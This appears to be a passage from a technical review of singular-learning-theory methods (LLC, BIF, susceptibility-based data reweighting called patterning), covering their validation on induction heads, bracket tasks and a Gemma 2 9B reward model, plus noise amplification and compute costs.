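Researchers also use the LLC to follow a network's development, comparing it with structures they can identify by other means. Wang, Hoogland and colleagues (2024), in *Differentiation and Specialization of Attention Heads via the Refined Local Learning Coefficient*, estimated an LLC for each head of a two-layer attention-only transformer throughout training. Separately, they classified the heads by function. Some attend to the previous or current token, and induction heads continue sequences seen earlier in the text. The rest mostly memorise multigrams, which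 are common combinations of tokens that need not be adjacent.

A clustering algorithm given only the LLC curves grouped the heads in a way that matched these types. In the second layer, heads with higher estimates had memorised more multigrams, while those with lower estimates followed simple rules such as matching brackets. Both results fit the idea that the LLC measures how much information a head holds.

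Two induction heads had nearly identical estimates at the end of training, but one had a clearly higher estimate than the other on computer code. Wang, Hoogland and colleagues predicted that this head had specialised in patterns common in code. They then removed each head in turn, and the contexts where removing this head did the most harm contained more punctuation and special characters, as predicted.

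All but one of these researchers were at Timaeus. They say they can't guarantee the values but have reason to believe the order of the heads is right. A bias that halved every estimate would leave the clusters and the order unchanged. The removal test is also more similar to the LLC than it looks, because both measure how much disturbing a head raises the loss, so a sampler that only perturbed each head strongly could have found the same specialisation.

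*Influence Dynamics and Stagewise Data Attribution* (2025) describes a similar check for the BIF. The experiment used a 14-million-parameter Pythia model trained from scratch, with a checkpoint saved every 100 steps for the first 20,000 steps, because the public checkpoints were too far apart to show when induction heads appear. The induction score of the heads that became induction heads began to rise just before the influence between repeated tokens did. This timing supports using the BIF to detect the circuit, though in this run testing the heads directly gave an earlier signal. The check is also easy to pass, because once the same heads help to predict both copies of a repeated sequence, almost any disturbance of those heads will raise the loss on both.

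A detector also has to give no signal when no circuit is forming, and a run in which the heads do specialise can't show how often it gives false positives. The Pythia-1B study by Ji and colleagues comes closer to testing this, because it compares the parts of a known bracket-matching circuit with the rest of the model.

The curvature of the model's components rose and fell almost together. Over training, the typical rank correlation between two components was 0.91 for their Fisher traces and 0.47 for their ablation effects. Across checkpoints, a component's trace had a correlation of 0.59 with its own ablation effect, but this dropped to 0.15 after Ji and colleagues controlled for the model's loss, weight size and training step.

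A component's curvature can also change because weights elsewhere in the network change. Ji and colleagues divided each change in a component's Fisher trace among the weights before it, its own weights and the weights after it. Its own weights accounted for only about a fifth of the change. Late in training, the traces rose because the inputs to each component had changed, even though the component's own weights typically pushed its trace down. That rise could be mistaken for a head learning something new when the learning had happened in earlier layers.

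Redundancy causes the opposite mistake. The eight heads of the first layer can compensate for one another, so removing all of them does far more damage than removing each one separately would suggest. Changes in the sum of their traces correlated at 0.71 with changes in the sum of the separate effects, but at only 0.03 with changes in the effect of removing all eight together. A monitor that added up estimates made one head at a time could miss the growth of a capability that the heads share.

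## Retraining on data reweighted by sampled covariances

Kreer and colleagues retrained networks to evaluate their influence scores. Patterning instead uses the estimates to choose the new training data. If the retrained model changes as intended, the estimates contained some usable information. The tests so far range from small transformers to a reward model with nine billion parameters, and the group that developed the method ran all of them.

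### From covariances to data weights

A reward model scores answers, and developers use those scores to train chatbots. Wang and colleagues used patterning to weaken their reward model's bias towards long and heavily formatted answers.

1. They chose three observables: the model's losses on the Easy, Normal and Hard parts of a benchmark. Style points to the better answer in the Easy part, is equal in the Normal part, and points to the worse answer in the Hard part.
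2. They ran SGLD chains around the trained weights and recorded, at each draw, the three observables and the loss on every training pair. A pair consists of one prompt, a preferred answer and a rejected answer.
3. They computed the susceptibility of each observable to each pair, which is a covariance with a minus sign. This gave a matrix $\chi$ with 3 rows and 74,508 columns.
4. They set a target $d\mu$, the change they wanted in each observable.
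5. They solved for the change in the data, $s=\chi^\top(\chi\chi^\top)^{-1}d\mu$. Of all the changes that would produce the target to first order, this one has the smallest sum of squares.
6. They gave pair $j$ the weight $\rho_j=1+\alpha s_j$, where $\alpha$ sets the strength, and trained again from the same starting model.

An invented matrix with two observables and three pairs shows the calculation.

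| | Pair A | Pair B | Pair C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Susceptibility of the Easy loss | 1 | −1 | 0 |
| Susceptibility of the Hard loss | 1 | 1 | −2 |
| Change in weight for a target of +1 and −1 | +1/3 | −2/3 | +1/3 |

Pair B loses weight because training on it moves both losses in the wrong direction. Pair A gains weight even though training on it raises the Hard loss, because the changes to B and C more than offset this increase.

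The inversion determines only three numbers, one per observable. Let $a = (\chi\chi^\top)^{-1}d\mu$. The weight of pair $j$ then changes by $-\mathrm{Cov}(a_1\phi_1+a_2\phi_2+a_3\phi_3,\;\ell_j-L)$, which depends on how the pair's loss varies with a fixed mixture of the benchmark losses. All 74,508 pairs share this mixture, so an error in $a$ affects all their weights.

### Inversion amplifies noise

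Singular value decomposition splits a susceptibility matrix into modes. Each mode links a pattern across the training data to a pattern across the observables, and its singular value is the strength of that link. Inverting the matrix divides by the singular value, so producing a given change in the observables through a weak link requires a large change in the data.

Suppose the singular values are 1 and 0.05, and sampling noise shifts each by 0.02. The relative error is 2 per cent in the strong mode and 40 per cent in the weak one. For a target of 1 in both modes, the exact solution changes the data by 1 in the strong mode and 20 in the weak one. If noise raises the singular values to 1.02 and 0.07, the computed changes are 0.98 and 14. If it lowers them to 0.98 and 0.03, the changes are 1.02 and 33.

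Noise can also mix the modes. If both singular values are exact but the estimated matrix has a false entry of 0.02 linking each mode to the other, the solution is 0.60 for the strong mode and 19.8 for the weak one. The change in the strong mode is 40 per cent too small because the calculation wrongly attributes part of the effect to the large change in the weak mode.

Singular values this far apart occur in the three-million-parameter transformer that Baker and colleagues studied. The first principal component of its susceptibilities accounts for 95.75 per cent of the variance, the second for 2.24 per cent and the fifth for 0.24 per cent. Singular values are proportional to the square root of the variance, so the second is about 15 per cent of the first and the fifth about 5 per cent.

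The usual remedy is ridge regularisation, which replaces the factor $1/\sigma$ for each mode with $\sigma/(\sigma^2+\lambda)$, where $\lambda$ is a small constant (not the LLC here). With $\lambda=0.0025$, the data change for the weak mode is 10, half the intended 20, but it depends much less on the estimate of $\sigma$. Estimates of 0.03 and 0.07 give 8.8 and 9.5, compared with 33 and 14 without regularisation.

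*Linear Response Estimators for Singular Statistical Models* (Elliott and Murfet, 2026) proves that the estimated covariances approach those under the true data distribution as $n\beta$ grows and $\beta$ shrinks. The theorem assumes exact posterior averages, and the paper leaves the bias added by SGLD for later work. The theorem also does not cover the inverse of the covariance matrix. The inverse ignores a singular value of exactly 0, but turns one estimated at 0.001 into a factor of 1,000. Wang and colleagues repeat this warning from Elliott and Murfet's primer, which recommends ridge regularisation, but they used the plain inverse and did not test whether ridge would change their results.

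In the primer, Elliott and Murfet also give an example of a chain that produces badly wrong covariances. They simulate a magnet as a grid of 400 spins, each pointing up or down, and take 20,000 draws at each temperature. At low temperatures the simulation gets stuck with nearly all spins pointing the same way, and the sampled covariances are far too small. They note that chains for neural networks stay in one region on purpose. But a chain that explores only part of that region would underestimate some covariances more than others, and the inversion would turn the underestimates into data changes that are too large.

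### Strengthening and suppressing an induction circuit

George Wang and Daniel Murfet reported the first tests in *Patterning* in January 2026. They used the same three-million-parameter transformer, in which the second principal component separates the induction circuit from the other heads. They targeted only this mode, so dividing by its singular value affected only the overall strength of the reweighting, and noise amplification was not a concern.

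They sampled with a step size of 0.0003, about a third of the one Baker and colleagues used, and took 300 draws from each of four chains. For a quadratic loss, a chain with the smaller step is stable up to a curvature of about 430, compared with about 123 for the larger step. They then scored a large sample of training tokens on the second component and weighted each token's loss by its score. Tokens with scores below −2 got a multiplier of 0, 1, 2 or 4, tokens with scores above 0 kept a multiplier of 1, and the rest got multipliers in between. They trained four models with each multiplier.

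| Multiplier | Induction heads | Variance in the second component (one model) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Almost none formed | 0.98% |
| 1 | Usually one, sometimes two | 2.96% |
| 2 | Formed earlier | 2.88% |
| 4 | Formed earlier and stronger, often three | 2.16% |

With a multiplier of 0, the heads' susceptibilities to induction patterns were about a tenth of the baseline. Susceptibilities to word parts, word endings, numbers and opening brackets also changed, so the suppression wasn't perfectly targeted. The models with a multiplier of 0 also had the highest loss on ordinary text.

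The effect is large and consistent, but it is weak evidence that the estimates are precise. The strongest tokens were mostly in repeated phrases, such as the later appearances of a rare biological term. A short program that looks for repeated token pairs could find many of them. Wang and Murfet did not compare their multipliers with such a program, or with the same multipliers assigned to random tokens. They showed that the second component picks out the right kind of token, which requires much less accuracy than ranking all the tokens correctly.

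### Choosing between two solutions with the same loss

The same study tested a harder kind of control. A small transformer has to decide whether a string of up to 40 brackets is properly nested. The training data leave out strings that have equal numbers of opening and closing brackets but in the wrong order, so counting brackets works as well in training as checking the nesting. Testing a model on the omitted strings shows which rule it has learned.

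When two solutions have equal loss, the free-energy formula favours the one with the lower LLC, by a factor of about $n$, the number of training examples, if the LLCs differ by 1. Wang and Murfet therefore looked for examples that would raise the LLC of one solution and not the other. They estimated susceptibilities for 1,024 training strings in 30 existing models and compared the three models that best followed the nesting rule with the three that followed it least.

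If the two rows of the matrix are orthogonal and equally long, the full formula reduces to a difference between susceptibilities. Wang and Murfet used this difference without computing the inverse. They looked at the strings with the largest differences, described them in words, and wrote programs to generate more. One dataset added strings that were properly nested apart from two extra closing brackets. The other added strings whose numbers of opening and closing brackets differed by two and that spent at least as long below balance as above it. For this second dataset, some of the most extreme strings were valid ones that they could not interpret, so they used the invalid strings, which were nearly as extreme.

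They trained 100 new models on each dataset, using ten seeds and ten orderings of the data.

| Training data | Mean accuracy on the left-out strings | Estimated LLC compared with the original data |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.310 | – |
| More "almost nested" strings | 0.004 | Higher for nesting models, unchanged for counting models (as predicted) |
| More "almost equal" strings | 0.497 | Lower for all models, most of all for nesting models (not as predicted) |

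When "almost nested" strings were added to the training data, all 100 models learned to count, even though both rules classify every added string correctly. With "almost equal" strings, more models learned nesting, but not for the intended reason. Those strings were supposed to raise the LLC of the counting solution, but its estimated LLC fell.

Wang and Murfet suggest that the linear approximation may have broken down, which is plausible because the "almost equal" dataset replaced about two thirds of the 100,000 invalid strings. Sampling error could also have contributed, and the experiment can't distinguish the two explanations. The retraining moved in the intended direction even though an estimate along the way had the wrong sign, so its success doesn't prove that the covariances were accurate.

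### Debiasing a reward model with nine billion parameters

In September 2026, Wang and colleagues applied the complete procedure, including the inversion, to a reward model built from Gemma 2 9B. The training data was Skywork-Reward-Preference v0.2, a public set of 77,012 pairs. They removed 2,504 pairs because cutting off long texts had made the two answers in each identical.

The observables came from RM-Bench, a benchmark of 1,327 prompts. Each prompt has a good and a bad answer, and each answer is written in a short version, a detailed version, and a detailed version with formatting. A comparison is rated Easy, Normal or Hard depending on the styles of the two answers. Random guessing picks the good answer 50 per cent of the time.

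Wang and colleagues chose the target (2, −1, −2) and a strength of $\alpha=250$ after trying several combinations. The target corresponds to a higher Easy loss, a lower Normal loss and a much lower Hard loss. A second version used fifteen observables, one for each difficulty level in five types of task, with $\alpha=350$. They retrained with five random seeds for each version. None of the observables came from RewardBench 2, which is a separate benchmark.

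| | Easy | Normal | Hard | RM-Bench overall | RewardBench 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original data | 87.6 | 70.6 | 42.4 | 66.9 | 77.4 |
| Three observables | 73.6 | 69.1 | 56.6 | 66.4 | 76.0 |
| Change | −14.0 ± 1.4 | −1.5 ± 0.4 | +14.2 ± 1.2 | −0.4 ± 0.4 | −1.4 ± 0.4 |
| Fifteen observables | 82.0 | 71.2 | 52.6 | 68.6 | 73.1 |
| Change | −5.6 ± 0.9 | +0.6 ± 0.5 | +10.2 ± 1.2 | +1.7 ± 0.4 | −4.3 ± 0.5 |

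The figures are percentages of correct choices, and the changes are in percentage points with standard errors. With three observables, accuracy rose on Hard comparisons by almost exactly as much as it fell on Easy ones, and it fell slightly on Normal comparisons, where style gives no help. The model therefore relied less on style but did not get better at judging content. SteerRM, another group's method, suppresses formatting features inside a reward model while it runs. It improved accuracy on Hard comparisons by up to 13.2 points in a different model, without retraining.

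The gain also varied by type of task. Hard accuracy rose from 29.9 to 65.9 per cent in chat and from 21.4 to 35.2 per cent in mathematics, but only from 29.1 to 29.4 per cent in code.

Even an exact covariance predicts only the response to a small change in the data. Here the first-order formula predicts that the Easy loss would rise by about 2 and the Hard loss would fall by about 2, although a model that gives both answers equal probability has a loss of only 0.69. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that the change was too large for the linear theory, and they use the calculation to choose the direction of the change and tuning to set its size.

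The weights had a mean of 0.97 and a standard deviation of 0.56, and 5.3 per cent were negative. For a negative weight, Wang and colleagues swapped the preferred and rejected answers and used the absolute value. Swapping multiplies the gradient that a negative weight would give by $e^f$, where $f$ is the model's score for the preferred answer minus its score for the other. At $f=2$ the gradient is 7.4 times the intended size.

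The fifteen-observable version allows a more detailed comparison of the targeted and actual changes. For each task type, the target was to raise the Easy loss and lower the Hard loss by the same amount.

| Type of task | Requested shift | Change in Easy accuracy | Change in Hard accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chat | 1.5 | −2.0 ± 0.9 | +12.1 ± 1.3 |
| Code | 2.0 | −2.1 ± 2.2 | +2.1 ± 2.2 |
| Mathematics | 1.0 | −17.2 ± 2.7 | +22.7 ± 3.9 |
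| Harmful prompts the model should refuse | 1.0 | −0.9 ± 0.3 | +0.8 ± 0.6 |
| Alarming but harmless prompts | 1.0 | −1.7 ± 0.7 | +9.8 ± 2.7 |

Code had the largest requested shift but showed no clear change in accuracy, even though at 29 per cent it had plenty of room to improve. Mathematics changed the most, with a requested shift half as large. Accuracy is not the same as loss, and accuracy on harmful prompts was already near 97 per cent, which left little room for improvement. Even so, the table is poor evidence that the inverted matrix predicts how much each observable will move.

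### The failure on harmless prompts

With three observables, accuracy on Easy comparisons for alarming but harmless prompts fell by 44.1 points. The benchmark's example is a question about killing an enemy in a video game, where the better answer is a reply and the worse one is a refusal. Replies are longer than refusals, so training against length also pushes the model towards refusing.

Wang and colleagues searched the training data for the same pattern and found 2,112 pairs in which the rejected answer was a refusal and the preferred answer was at least twice as long. These pairs had an average weight of 0.27. The weights were negative for 27.3 per cent of them, so retraining taught the model to prefer the refusal in those cases. Comparable pairs without a refusal had an average weight of 0.56, so length explains about 60 per cent of the reduction in weight.

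They then set all 2,112 weights back to 1 and retrained five times. The fall on Easy comparisons shrank from 44.1 to 13.3 points, and the fall on Normal ones from 16.8 to 4.5. The overall gain on Hard comparisons was unaffected, at 14.6 points. Since only those weights changed and the failure mostly went away, this is good evidence that they caused most of it. The experiment shows that the weights can be inspected and corrected, but it doesn't test whether a second set of chains would have given the same weights.

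The failure was also largely due to the target. The three observables pooled all task types, so targeting a higher Easy loss meant targeting a higher loss on harmless prompts too. With fifteen observables, the fall was only 1.7 points.

### Using the weights on other models

Wang and colleagues also reused the weights from Gemma 2 9B to train three other reward models, without any new sampling.

| Model | Observables | Easy | Hard | RewardBench 2 |
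|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 3 | −17.7 ± 2.3 | +16.0 ± 1.0 | −3.2 ± 0.5 |
| Gemma 2 27B | 3 | −16.0 ± 1.2 | +13.6 ± 0.8 | −2.2 ± 0.4 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 3 | −2.1 ± 1.1 | +2.8 ± 1.6 | −0.6 ± 0.5 |
| Gemma 2 2B | 15 | −9.3 ± 1.5 | +8.3 ± 1.5 | −6.5 ± 0.7 |
| Gemma 2 27B | 15 | −1.1 ± 0.5 | +6.7 ± 0.6 | −4.0 ± 0.4 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 15 | −3.9 ± 1.1 | +1.9 ± 1.1 | −4.8 ± 0.7 |

The transfer within the Gemma family is strong evidence that the weights contain a real signal, because sampling noise from the 9B model would not have shifted the 2B and 27B models by similar amounts in the same direction. Wang and colleagues suggest that the weights capture something about the data rather than only the model. The Llama results only partly support this, because the same data and weights had about a fifth as much effect on Llama.

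With fifteen observables, Llama lost 4.8 points on RewardBench 2 and gained only 1.9 on Hard. The loss transferred in full, but most of the gain did not. The loss may come from uneven weighting in general, because unequal weights reduce the number of examples that effectively contribute to training. The effective sample size, usually computed as the square of the sum of the weights divided by the sum of their squares, is about 75 per cent of the dataset for the three-observable weights and about 44 per cent for the fifteen-observable weights. The fifteen-observable version also swapped the answers in 18.1 per cent of pairs.

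### What success shows about the estimates

A reweighting can work even if most of the individual weights are inaccurate, because training adds up gradients from many pairs and their average direction can still be useful. Suppose the correct weight changes have a standard deviation of 1 and the estimates have independent errors with a standard deviation of 3. Individual estimates then have a correlation of only 0.32 with the correct values, but averaging over 2,000 similar pairs reduces the error to 0.07.

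However, averaging only helps if the errors are independent, and here they are not, because all 74,508 columns come from the same 400 draws. If the losses on 2,000 similar pairs rise and fall together from draw to draw, their errors are correlated too, and the average is about as uncertain as the estimate for a single pair. This error shrinks with more draws but not with more training data.

The five seeds don't measure it either. Wang and colleagues computed the weights once and varied only the retraining, so the standard error of 1.2 points measures variation between training runs with the same weights. The study also leaves out several controls that would isolate the sampler's contribution.

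| Control | In the Gemma study? | What it would test |
|---|---|---|
| Weights from independent chains | No | Whether the sampling is repeatable |
| The same weights shuffled among pairs | No | How much comes from uneven weights and swapped answers in general |
| Weights from gradients, without sampling | No | Whether the chains add anything |
| Benchmark items left out of the target | No | Whether the gain extends to new prompts |
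| Weights based on answer length | Yes, one run at one strength | Whether a simple rule is enough |

The shuffled control matters because the original model scored below 50 per cent on Hard comparisons. Any damage that made its choices more random would raise Hard accuracy and lower Easy accuracy. Such damage could raise Hard accuracy only to 50 per cent, so it could explain at most 7.6 of the 14.2 points gained. It would also have lowered Normal accuracy more than was observed. In Llama, Hard accuracy rose from 46.6 to 49.4 per cent, so more random choices could account for the whole gain.

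At the settings of the Gemma study, each covariance should be mostly a dot product of gradients. Such dot products did better than the sampled scores in Kreer and colleagues' test on Pythia-14M. A researcher could approximate them by taking one small gradient step on each benchmark loss and measuring how every training pair's loss changes. With three observables, this takes four loss evaluations per pair instead of 400. If the resulting weights debiased the model as well as the sampled ones did, the Gemma result would not be evidence for Langevin sampling.

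Wang and colleagues used the same 1,327 RM-Bench prompts to define the target and to measure the result. RewardBench 2 is independent of both the training data and the target, but they consulted it when choosing the target and the strength, so they treat it as a validation set. A simple improvement would be to compute the weights from half of the RM-Bench prompts and report accuracy on the other half.

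The length control is the most informative comparison in the study. Wang and colleagues gave less weight to pairs whose preferred answer was longer, at a strength matched to the patterning weights. Accuracy rose by 30.0 points on Hard but fell by 41.3 on Easy and 9.4 on RewardBench 2. In the matching single run, patterning raised Hard by 12.2 points and lowered Easy by 13.6 and RewardBench 2 by 1.5. If the effects of the length rule scale linearly, a weaker version that also gained 12.2 points on Hard would lower Easy by about 17 points and RewardBench 2 by 3.8. Patterning would still do better on both, but the comparison rests on one run, and Wang and colleagues did not tune the length rule.

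The published averages can also be used to check the sampling. The average susceptibility over all training pairs should be zero for every observable, because the overall loss is the average of the pair losses. For Hard chat comparisons it is −0.027. That error is not negligible, since it is about a third the size of the average for OffsetBias (−0.074), a subset of the data built to counter style bias. Wang and colleagues attribute it to estimating the overall loss from minibatches. As in Baker and colleagues' study, the error is probably the same for every pair and would disappear if they subtracted each row's average, but here it enters the matrix that they invert.

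### Stability needed before an expensive run

A developer with one large training run can't average over five seeds, so the weights have to be stable before the run begins. The check that needs the least compute reuses existing draws. With four chains, one can compute the weights from two chains and again from the other two, then correlate the two sets of weights. If the correlation is $r$, the reliability of weights based on all four chains is about $2r/(1+r)$. A correlation of 0.6 gives a reliability of 0.75, so a quarter of the variance in the weights is noise.

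That may be acceptable for a gentle reweighting, but not for swapping answers. Given the spread of the three-observable weights, each weight would have an error of about 0.28. In a bell-shaped distribution like this one, most negative weights would then be within two standard errors of zero, so the developer could not tell which preferences to reverse. A sensible rule would be to swap answers only where independent sets of chains agree that the weight is clearly negative, and to set the other negative weights to zero.

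The developer should also repeat the sampling with half the step size and longer chains, and with the pull toward the starting point doubled and halved, because agreement between chains that start at the same model weights isn't enough. If these changes move the data weights by more than the difference between chains, the result depends on a setting that nobody knows how to choose.

The noise in each mode also has to be small compared with that mode's singular value. Reducing the error in the weak mode of the earlier example from 40 to 10 per cent means cutting the noise to a quarter, which takes 16 times as many independent draws. Alternatively, a developer could use ridge regularisation or choose a target that avoids the weak modes. Choosing between these options requires the singular values, which Wang and colleagues do not report.

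Agreement between data weights is an indirect measure, so a pilot should compare retrained models. In the Gemma study, the change in Hard accuracy had a standard deviation of about 2.7 points between seeds. If a small model is retrained with several independently sampled sets of data weights and the results differ by no more than that, sampling noise is not the main risk. The Llama result suggests that the small model should come from the same family as the large one. The pilot should also test performance outside the target, because the overall RM-Bench score changed by only 0.4 points and the collapse on harmless prompts was not visible until the results were broken down by task type.

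## Compute cost and the distance from tested models to frontier models

Repeating the sampling with other settings, as a developer should do before a large run, multiplies the cost of an estimate, so it matters what one set of chains costs. The computation has two parts. Gradients move the chains, and forward passes (running the model once on an example) measure the losses at each draw. A gradient takes a forward pass plus a backward pass, which costs about twice as much. Counted in forward passes, the total is roughly

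$$\text{cost} \approx K\,(3\,C\,S\,m + N\,n)$$

for $C$ chains of $S$ steps each with minibatches of $m$ examples, $N$ draws across all chains and $n$ examples to score at each draw. $K$ is the number of components, such as attention heads, that get their own chains.

Computing the losses on 80,000 examples at each of 200 draws in four chains takes 64 million forward passes. With 30 steps between draws and minibatches of 16, the gradients add the equivalent of only 1.2 million, so computing the losses uses about 98 per cent of the compute. An LLC estimate needs only average losses, so it avoids almost all of those forward passes. For Pythia-6.9B, Urdshals and colleagues took 400 gradient steps in total per estimate, which helps to explain why LLCs were estimated early for models of that size.

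### Measured costs

Baker and colleagues report hardware and running times for their three-million-parameter transformer, and approximate prices for two Pythia models. The table converts dollars to hours at an assumed $2 per GPU-hour. The A100 and B200 are Nvidia GPUs, and a B200 does several times as much work per hour as an A100.

| Model | Susceptibilities estimated | Reported cost | GPU-hours |
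|---|---|---|---|
| 3M-parameter transformer | Whole datasets, 29 checkpoints | 10 A100s for about 20 hours | 200 |
| Same architecture, four seeds | Single tokens, one checkpoint each | 16 A100s for 50 hours | 800 |
| Pythia-410M | 384 heads, one checkpoint | about $2,000 | about 1,000 |
| Pythia-1.4B | 384 heads, one checkpoint | about $5,000 | about 2,500 |
| Gemma 2 9B reward model | All weights together, one checkpoint | 2,000 B200-hours | 2,000 |

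The Gemma 2 9B run by Wang and colleagues took about as much compute as the Pythia-1.4B run, although the model is more than six times as large, mainly because the Gemma run needed one set of chains instead of 384. Sampling each of Gemma 2 9B's 672 attention heads separately, with the same compute per set of chains, would take about 1.3 million GPU-hours.

Baker and colleagues see no theoretical or practical obstacle to sampling models with ten billion parameters and don't consider the cost prohibitive. If the cost per head grows in proportion to model size, sampling all 1,000 heads of a ten-billion-parameter model would cost about $93,000 per checkpoint. They mention preliminary work suggesting that sampling a small share of the heads may be enough. They expect analyzing a series of checkpoints across training to cost about as much as training the model.

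The Gemma run took about 63 million forward passes, covering 400 draws over the two answers in each of 74,508 pairs, plus the benchmark's answers. Each GPU processed about nine answers per second. Training the reward model once on the same pairs takes the equivalent of about 450,000 forward passes. By this count, the sampling used as much compute as about 140 retrainings. Each new target requires another retraining, which adds little compute compared with the sampling.

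### Comparison with EK-FAC

Kreer and colleagues measured running times for the BIF and EK-FAC on Pythia models of increasing size. Both methods scored 400 training sequences against 18 queries on four A100s, with each sequence cut or padded to 150 tokens. The BIF used four chains of 500 draws. For the largest models it was about 100 times faster than EK-FAC and used the same amount of GPU memory.

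Most of EK-FAC's time went into fitting its approximation of the curvature. This step used a million passages of text, and its length doesn't depend on how many examples a researcher later scores. Kreer and colleagues also moved part of the EK-FAC calculation to the slower CPU to avoid running out of memory. The BIF has no fitting stage, but every additional training sequence adds 2,000 forward passes, one per draw. If the BIF is 100 times faster with 400 sequences, its speed advantage disappears at about 50,000. This supports using the BIF for small, targeted questions. Kreer and colleagues consider classical methods more efficient for attributing behaviour to whole sequences at large scale.

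Which method is faster also depends on model size. On the image classifier with two million weights, where EK-FAC is quick to fit, it was about five times faster than the BIF. The BIF has a clearer advantage for influence between single tokens, because one forward pass gives the loss on every token in a sequence, while EK-FAC would need a separate scoring pass for each token.

### How cost grows with model size and accuracy

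The compute for a forward pass is roughly proportional to the number of weights it uses. Baker and colleagues write the total compute as $mC(T+kF)$, where $m$ is the number of components, $C$ the number of samples, $T$ the compute for a training step, $F$ the compute for a forward pass and $k$ the number of datasets. They treat $C$ as roughly constant, at around a hundred. The forecast for larger models depends heavily on that assumption, because larger models have needed smaller step sizes and so may need longer chains. At the settings Urdshals and colleagues used for Pythia-6.9B, a chain would need about 3,300 steps to reach 95 per cent of its final variance in a flat direction, but they ran only 100.

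Steep directions limit the step size, and the flat directions then take longer to explore. Let $\mu$ be the largest curvature.

1. Suppose the step size may inflate the variance in the steepest direction by about 5 per cent. Each step then removes a tenth of the displacement in that direction.
2. In a flat direction only the pull acts, so the same step removes a smaller fraction, $0.1/(1+n\beta\mu/\gamma)$.
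3. One independent draw of a product of displacements takes about the reciprocal of that fraction, or $10\,(1+n\beta\mu/\gamma)$ steps.

If the largest curvature were 1,000, this would be 70 steps at the Gemma settings and about 64,000 at the library settings that Ji and colleagues tried in Pythia-1B. Preconditioning narrows the gap if the steep directions line up with individual weights. The Gemma settings need few steps because the pull is strong, but the strong pull also makes the covariances close to gradient dot products.

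Halving the sampling error takes four times as many effective draws. If every extra draw had to be scored, this would raise the Gemma total from 2,000 to 8,000 GPU-hours. Spacing the draws further apart takes less compute. By the earlier rough calculation, the 400 Gemma draws are equivalent to about 30 independent ones at the nominal step size. Taking 300 steps between draws instead of 30 would raise that to about 250 and increase total compute by only about 16 per cent, because gradients account for so little of the total.

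Searching for sampler settings takes additional compute, and Kreer and colleagues warn that these sweeps can take longer than the final estimate. Their grid for the image classifier had 20 combinations of $n\beta$ and $\gamma$. A grid of that size would take 40,000 GPU-hours with full Gemma runs, but far fewer with a small sample of the training pairs.

### Scoring the data for a very large model

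The compute needed for post-training data looks manageable. If the Gemma run were scaled up to a hypothetical model with a trillion weights, all active for every token, it would take about 220,000 B200-hours for the same 74,508 pairs. A cluster of 10,000 B200s would finish in under a day.

If a model trains on each pretraining document once, training takes about three forward passes' worth of compute per document, while scoring a document at 400 draws takes 400 passes. Scoring all the pretraining data would therefore take about 133 times the compute of the training run. There are two obvious ways to avoid this.

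A developer could score samples from each data source and reweight whole sources. Scoring 1,000 sequences of 1,024 tokens from each of 1,000 sources takes 400 million forward passes, which is less than 1 per cent of the training compute for a run on 15 trillion tokens. But the developer would lose the per-example weights that distinguish patterning from ordinary adjustment of the data mixture.

The other option is to score the data with a smaller model. At 400 draws, scoring every document takes as much compute as training the large model if the small one is about 1/133 of its size, or 7.5 billion parameters for a trillion-parameter model. Wang and colleagues found that weights from Gemma 2 9B also debiased the 27B model, which reduces the compute by a factor of about three. Relying on transfer across a factor of 133 extrapolates far beyond that result, and their weaker result on Llama suggests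 that the small model must closely resemble the large one.

### Memory

The preconditioned sampler keeps four arrays the size of the model: the current weights, the trained weights that the sampler is pulled back towards, the gradient, and the running average that sets the step sizes. For nine billion weights in 32-bit precision, each array takes 36 GB and all four take 144 GB. Training with the common Adam optimiser also takes four such arrays, so a developer who can train a model has enough memory to sample it. Running several chains at once multiplies the memory needed.

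Saving 400 sampled copies of Gemma 2 9B would take about 14 TB. The sampler can instead discard each copy and keep only the losses, which take about 120 MB for 400 draws and 74,508 pairs. A researcher who later wanted to measure a new observable would then have to run the chains again. EK-FAC has to store its fitted matrices, which took up 41 GiB of disk space for Pythia-2.8B.

### The largest model for each kind of evidence

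| Kind of evidence | Largest model | Parameters | Study |
|---|---|---|---|
| Covariances with provable properties | Noisy Turing machine | 60 | Snikkers and colleagues |
| Exact LLC at generic solutions | Deep linear network | 12,500 | Hitchcock and Hoogland |
| Exact LLC at the most degenerate solutions | Deep linear network | 360 million | Hitchcock and Hoogland |
| Same pattern across training seeds | Two-layer transformer | 3 million | Baker and colleagues |
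| Influence scores against retrained models, with a wide sweep of settings | Pythia-14M | 14 million | Kreer and colleagues |
| Distance that chains travel, at several settings | Pythia-1B | 1 billion | Ji and colleagues |
| Influence scores against EK-FAC | Pythia-2.8B | 2.8 billion | Kreer and colleagues |
| LLC against compression | Pythia-6.9B | 6.9 billion | Urdshals and colleagues |
| Retraining on reweighted data | Gemma 2 9B (27B with reused weights) | 9 billion | Wang and colleagues |

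The more directly a test measures accuracy, the smaller the model. Every test above 360 million parameters lacks a known answer.

The studies in the table come from Timaeus, Resolution, the UK's AI Security Institute and universities. Companies that train frontier models could be using such estimates without publishing them, so someone may have sampled a larger model than any in the table.

Results from larger models are also harder to interpret. Principal component analysis picked out the induction circuit in Baker and colleagues' small transformer, but they don't expect it to be enough for larger models. They leave open whether more complex methods will find more complex structure there.

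### What changes in a frontier training run

| Difference | Tested? | Closest evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Weights far from a minimum | Yes, with poor results | Pythia-1B on a bracket task |
| Data mixture that changes during training | In part | Gemma reward model, sampled on its last stage only |
| Reinforcement learning | Only in a toy setting | Gridworld agents |
| Low-precision weights | In use, effect on accuracy untested | Pythia speed benchmark in bfloat16 |
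| Mixture-of-experts architecture | No | All the language models in the studies above are dense |

**Weights not at a minimum.** Developers usually stop pretraining when the compute budget runs out, so a frontier checkpoint is unlikely to be at a minimum. Kreer and colleagues point out that the BIF, unlike the classical influence function, is defined at any checkpoint. But if the gradient at the checkpoint isn't zero, the chain drifts toward lower loss. In nearly flat directions the centre of the draws moves by about $n\beta/\gamma$ times the gradient, so the estimated covariance is that of a model trained a little further.

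The posterior is defined using one loss function, but a frontier model is trained in several stages on different data, and its final weights may not minimise the loss for any stage. Wang and colleagues started from a pretrained, instruction-tuned model and ran their chains using only the loss on the preference pairs. The earlier stages affected the chains only through the starting weights and the term that pulls the chains back toward those weights. This is reasonable for a question about preference data, but it can't show how a change to the pretraining data would affect the final model.

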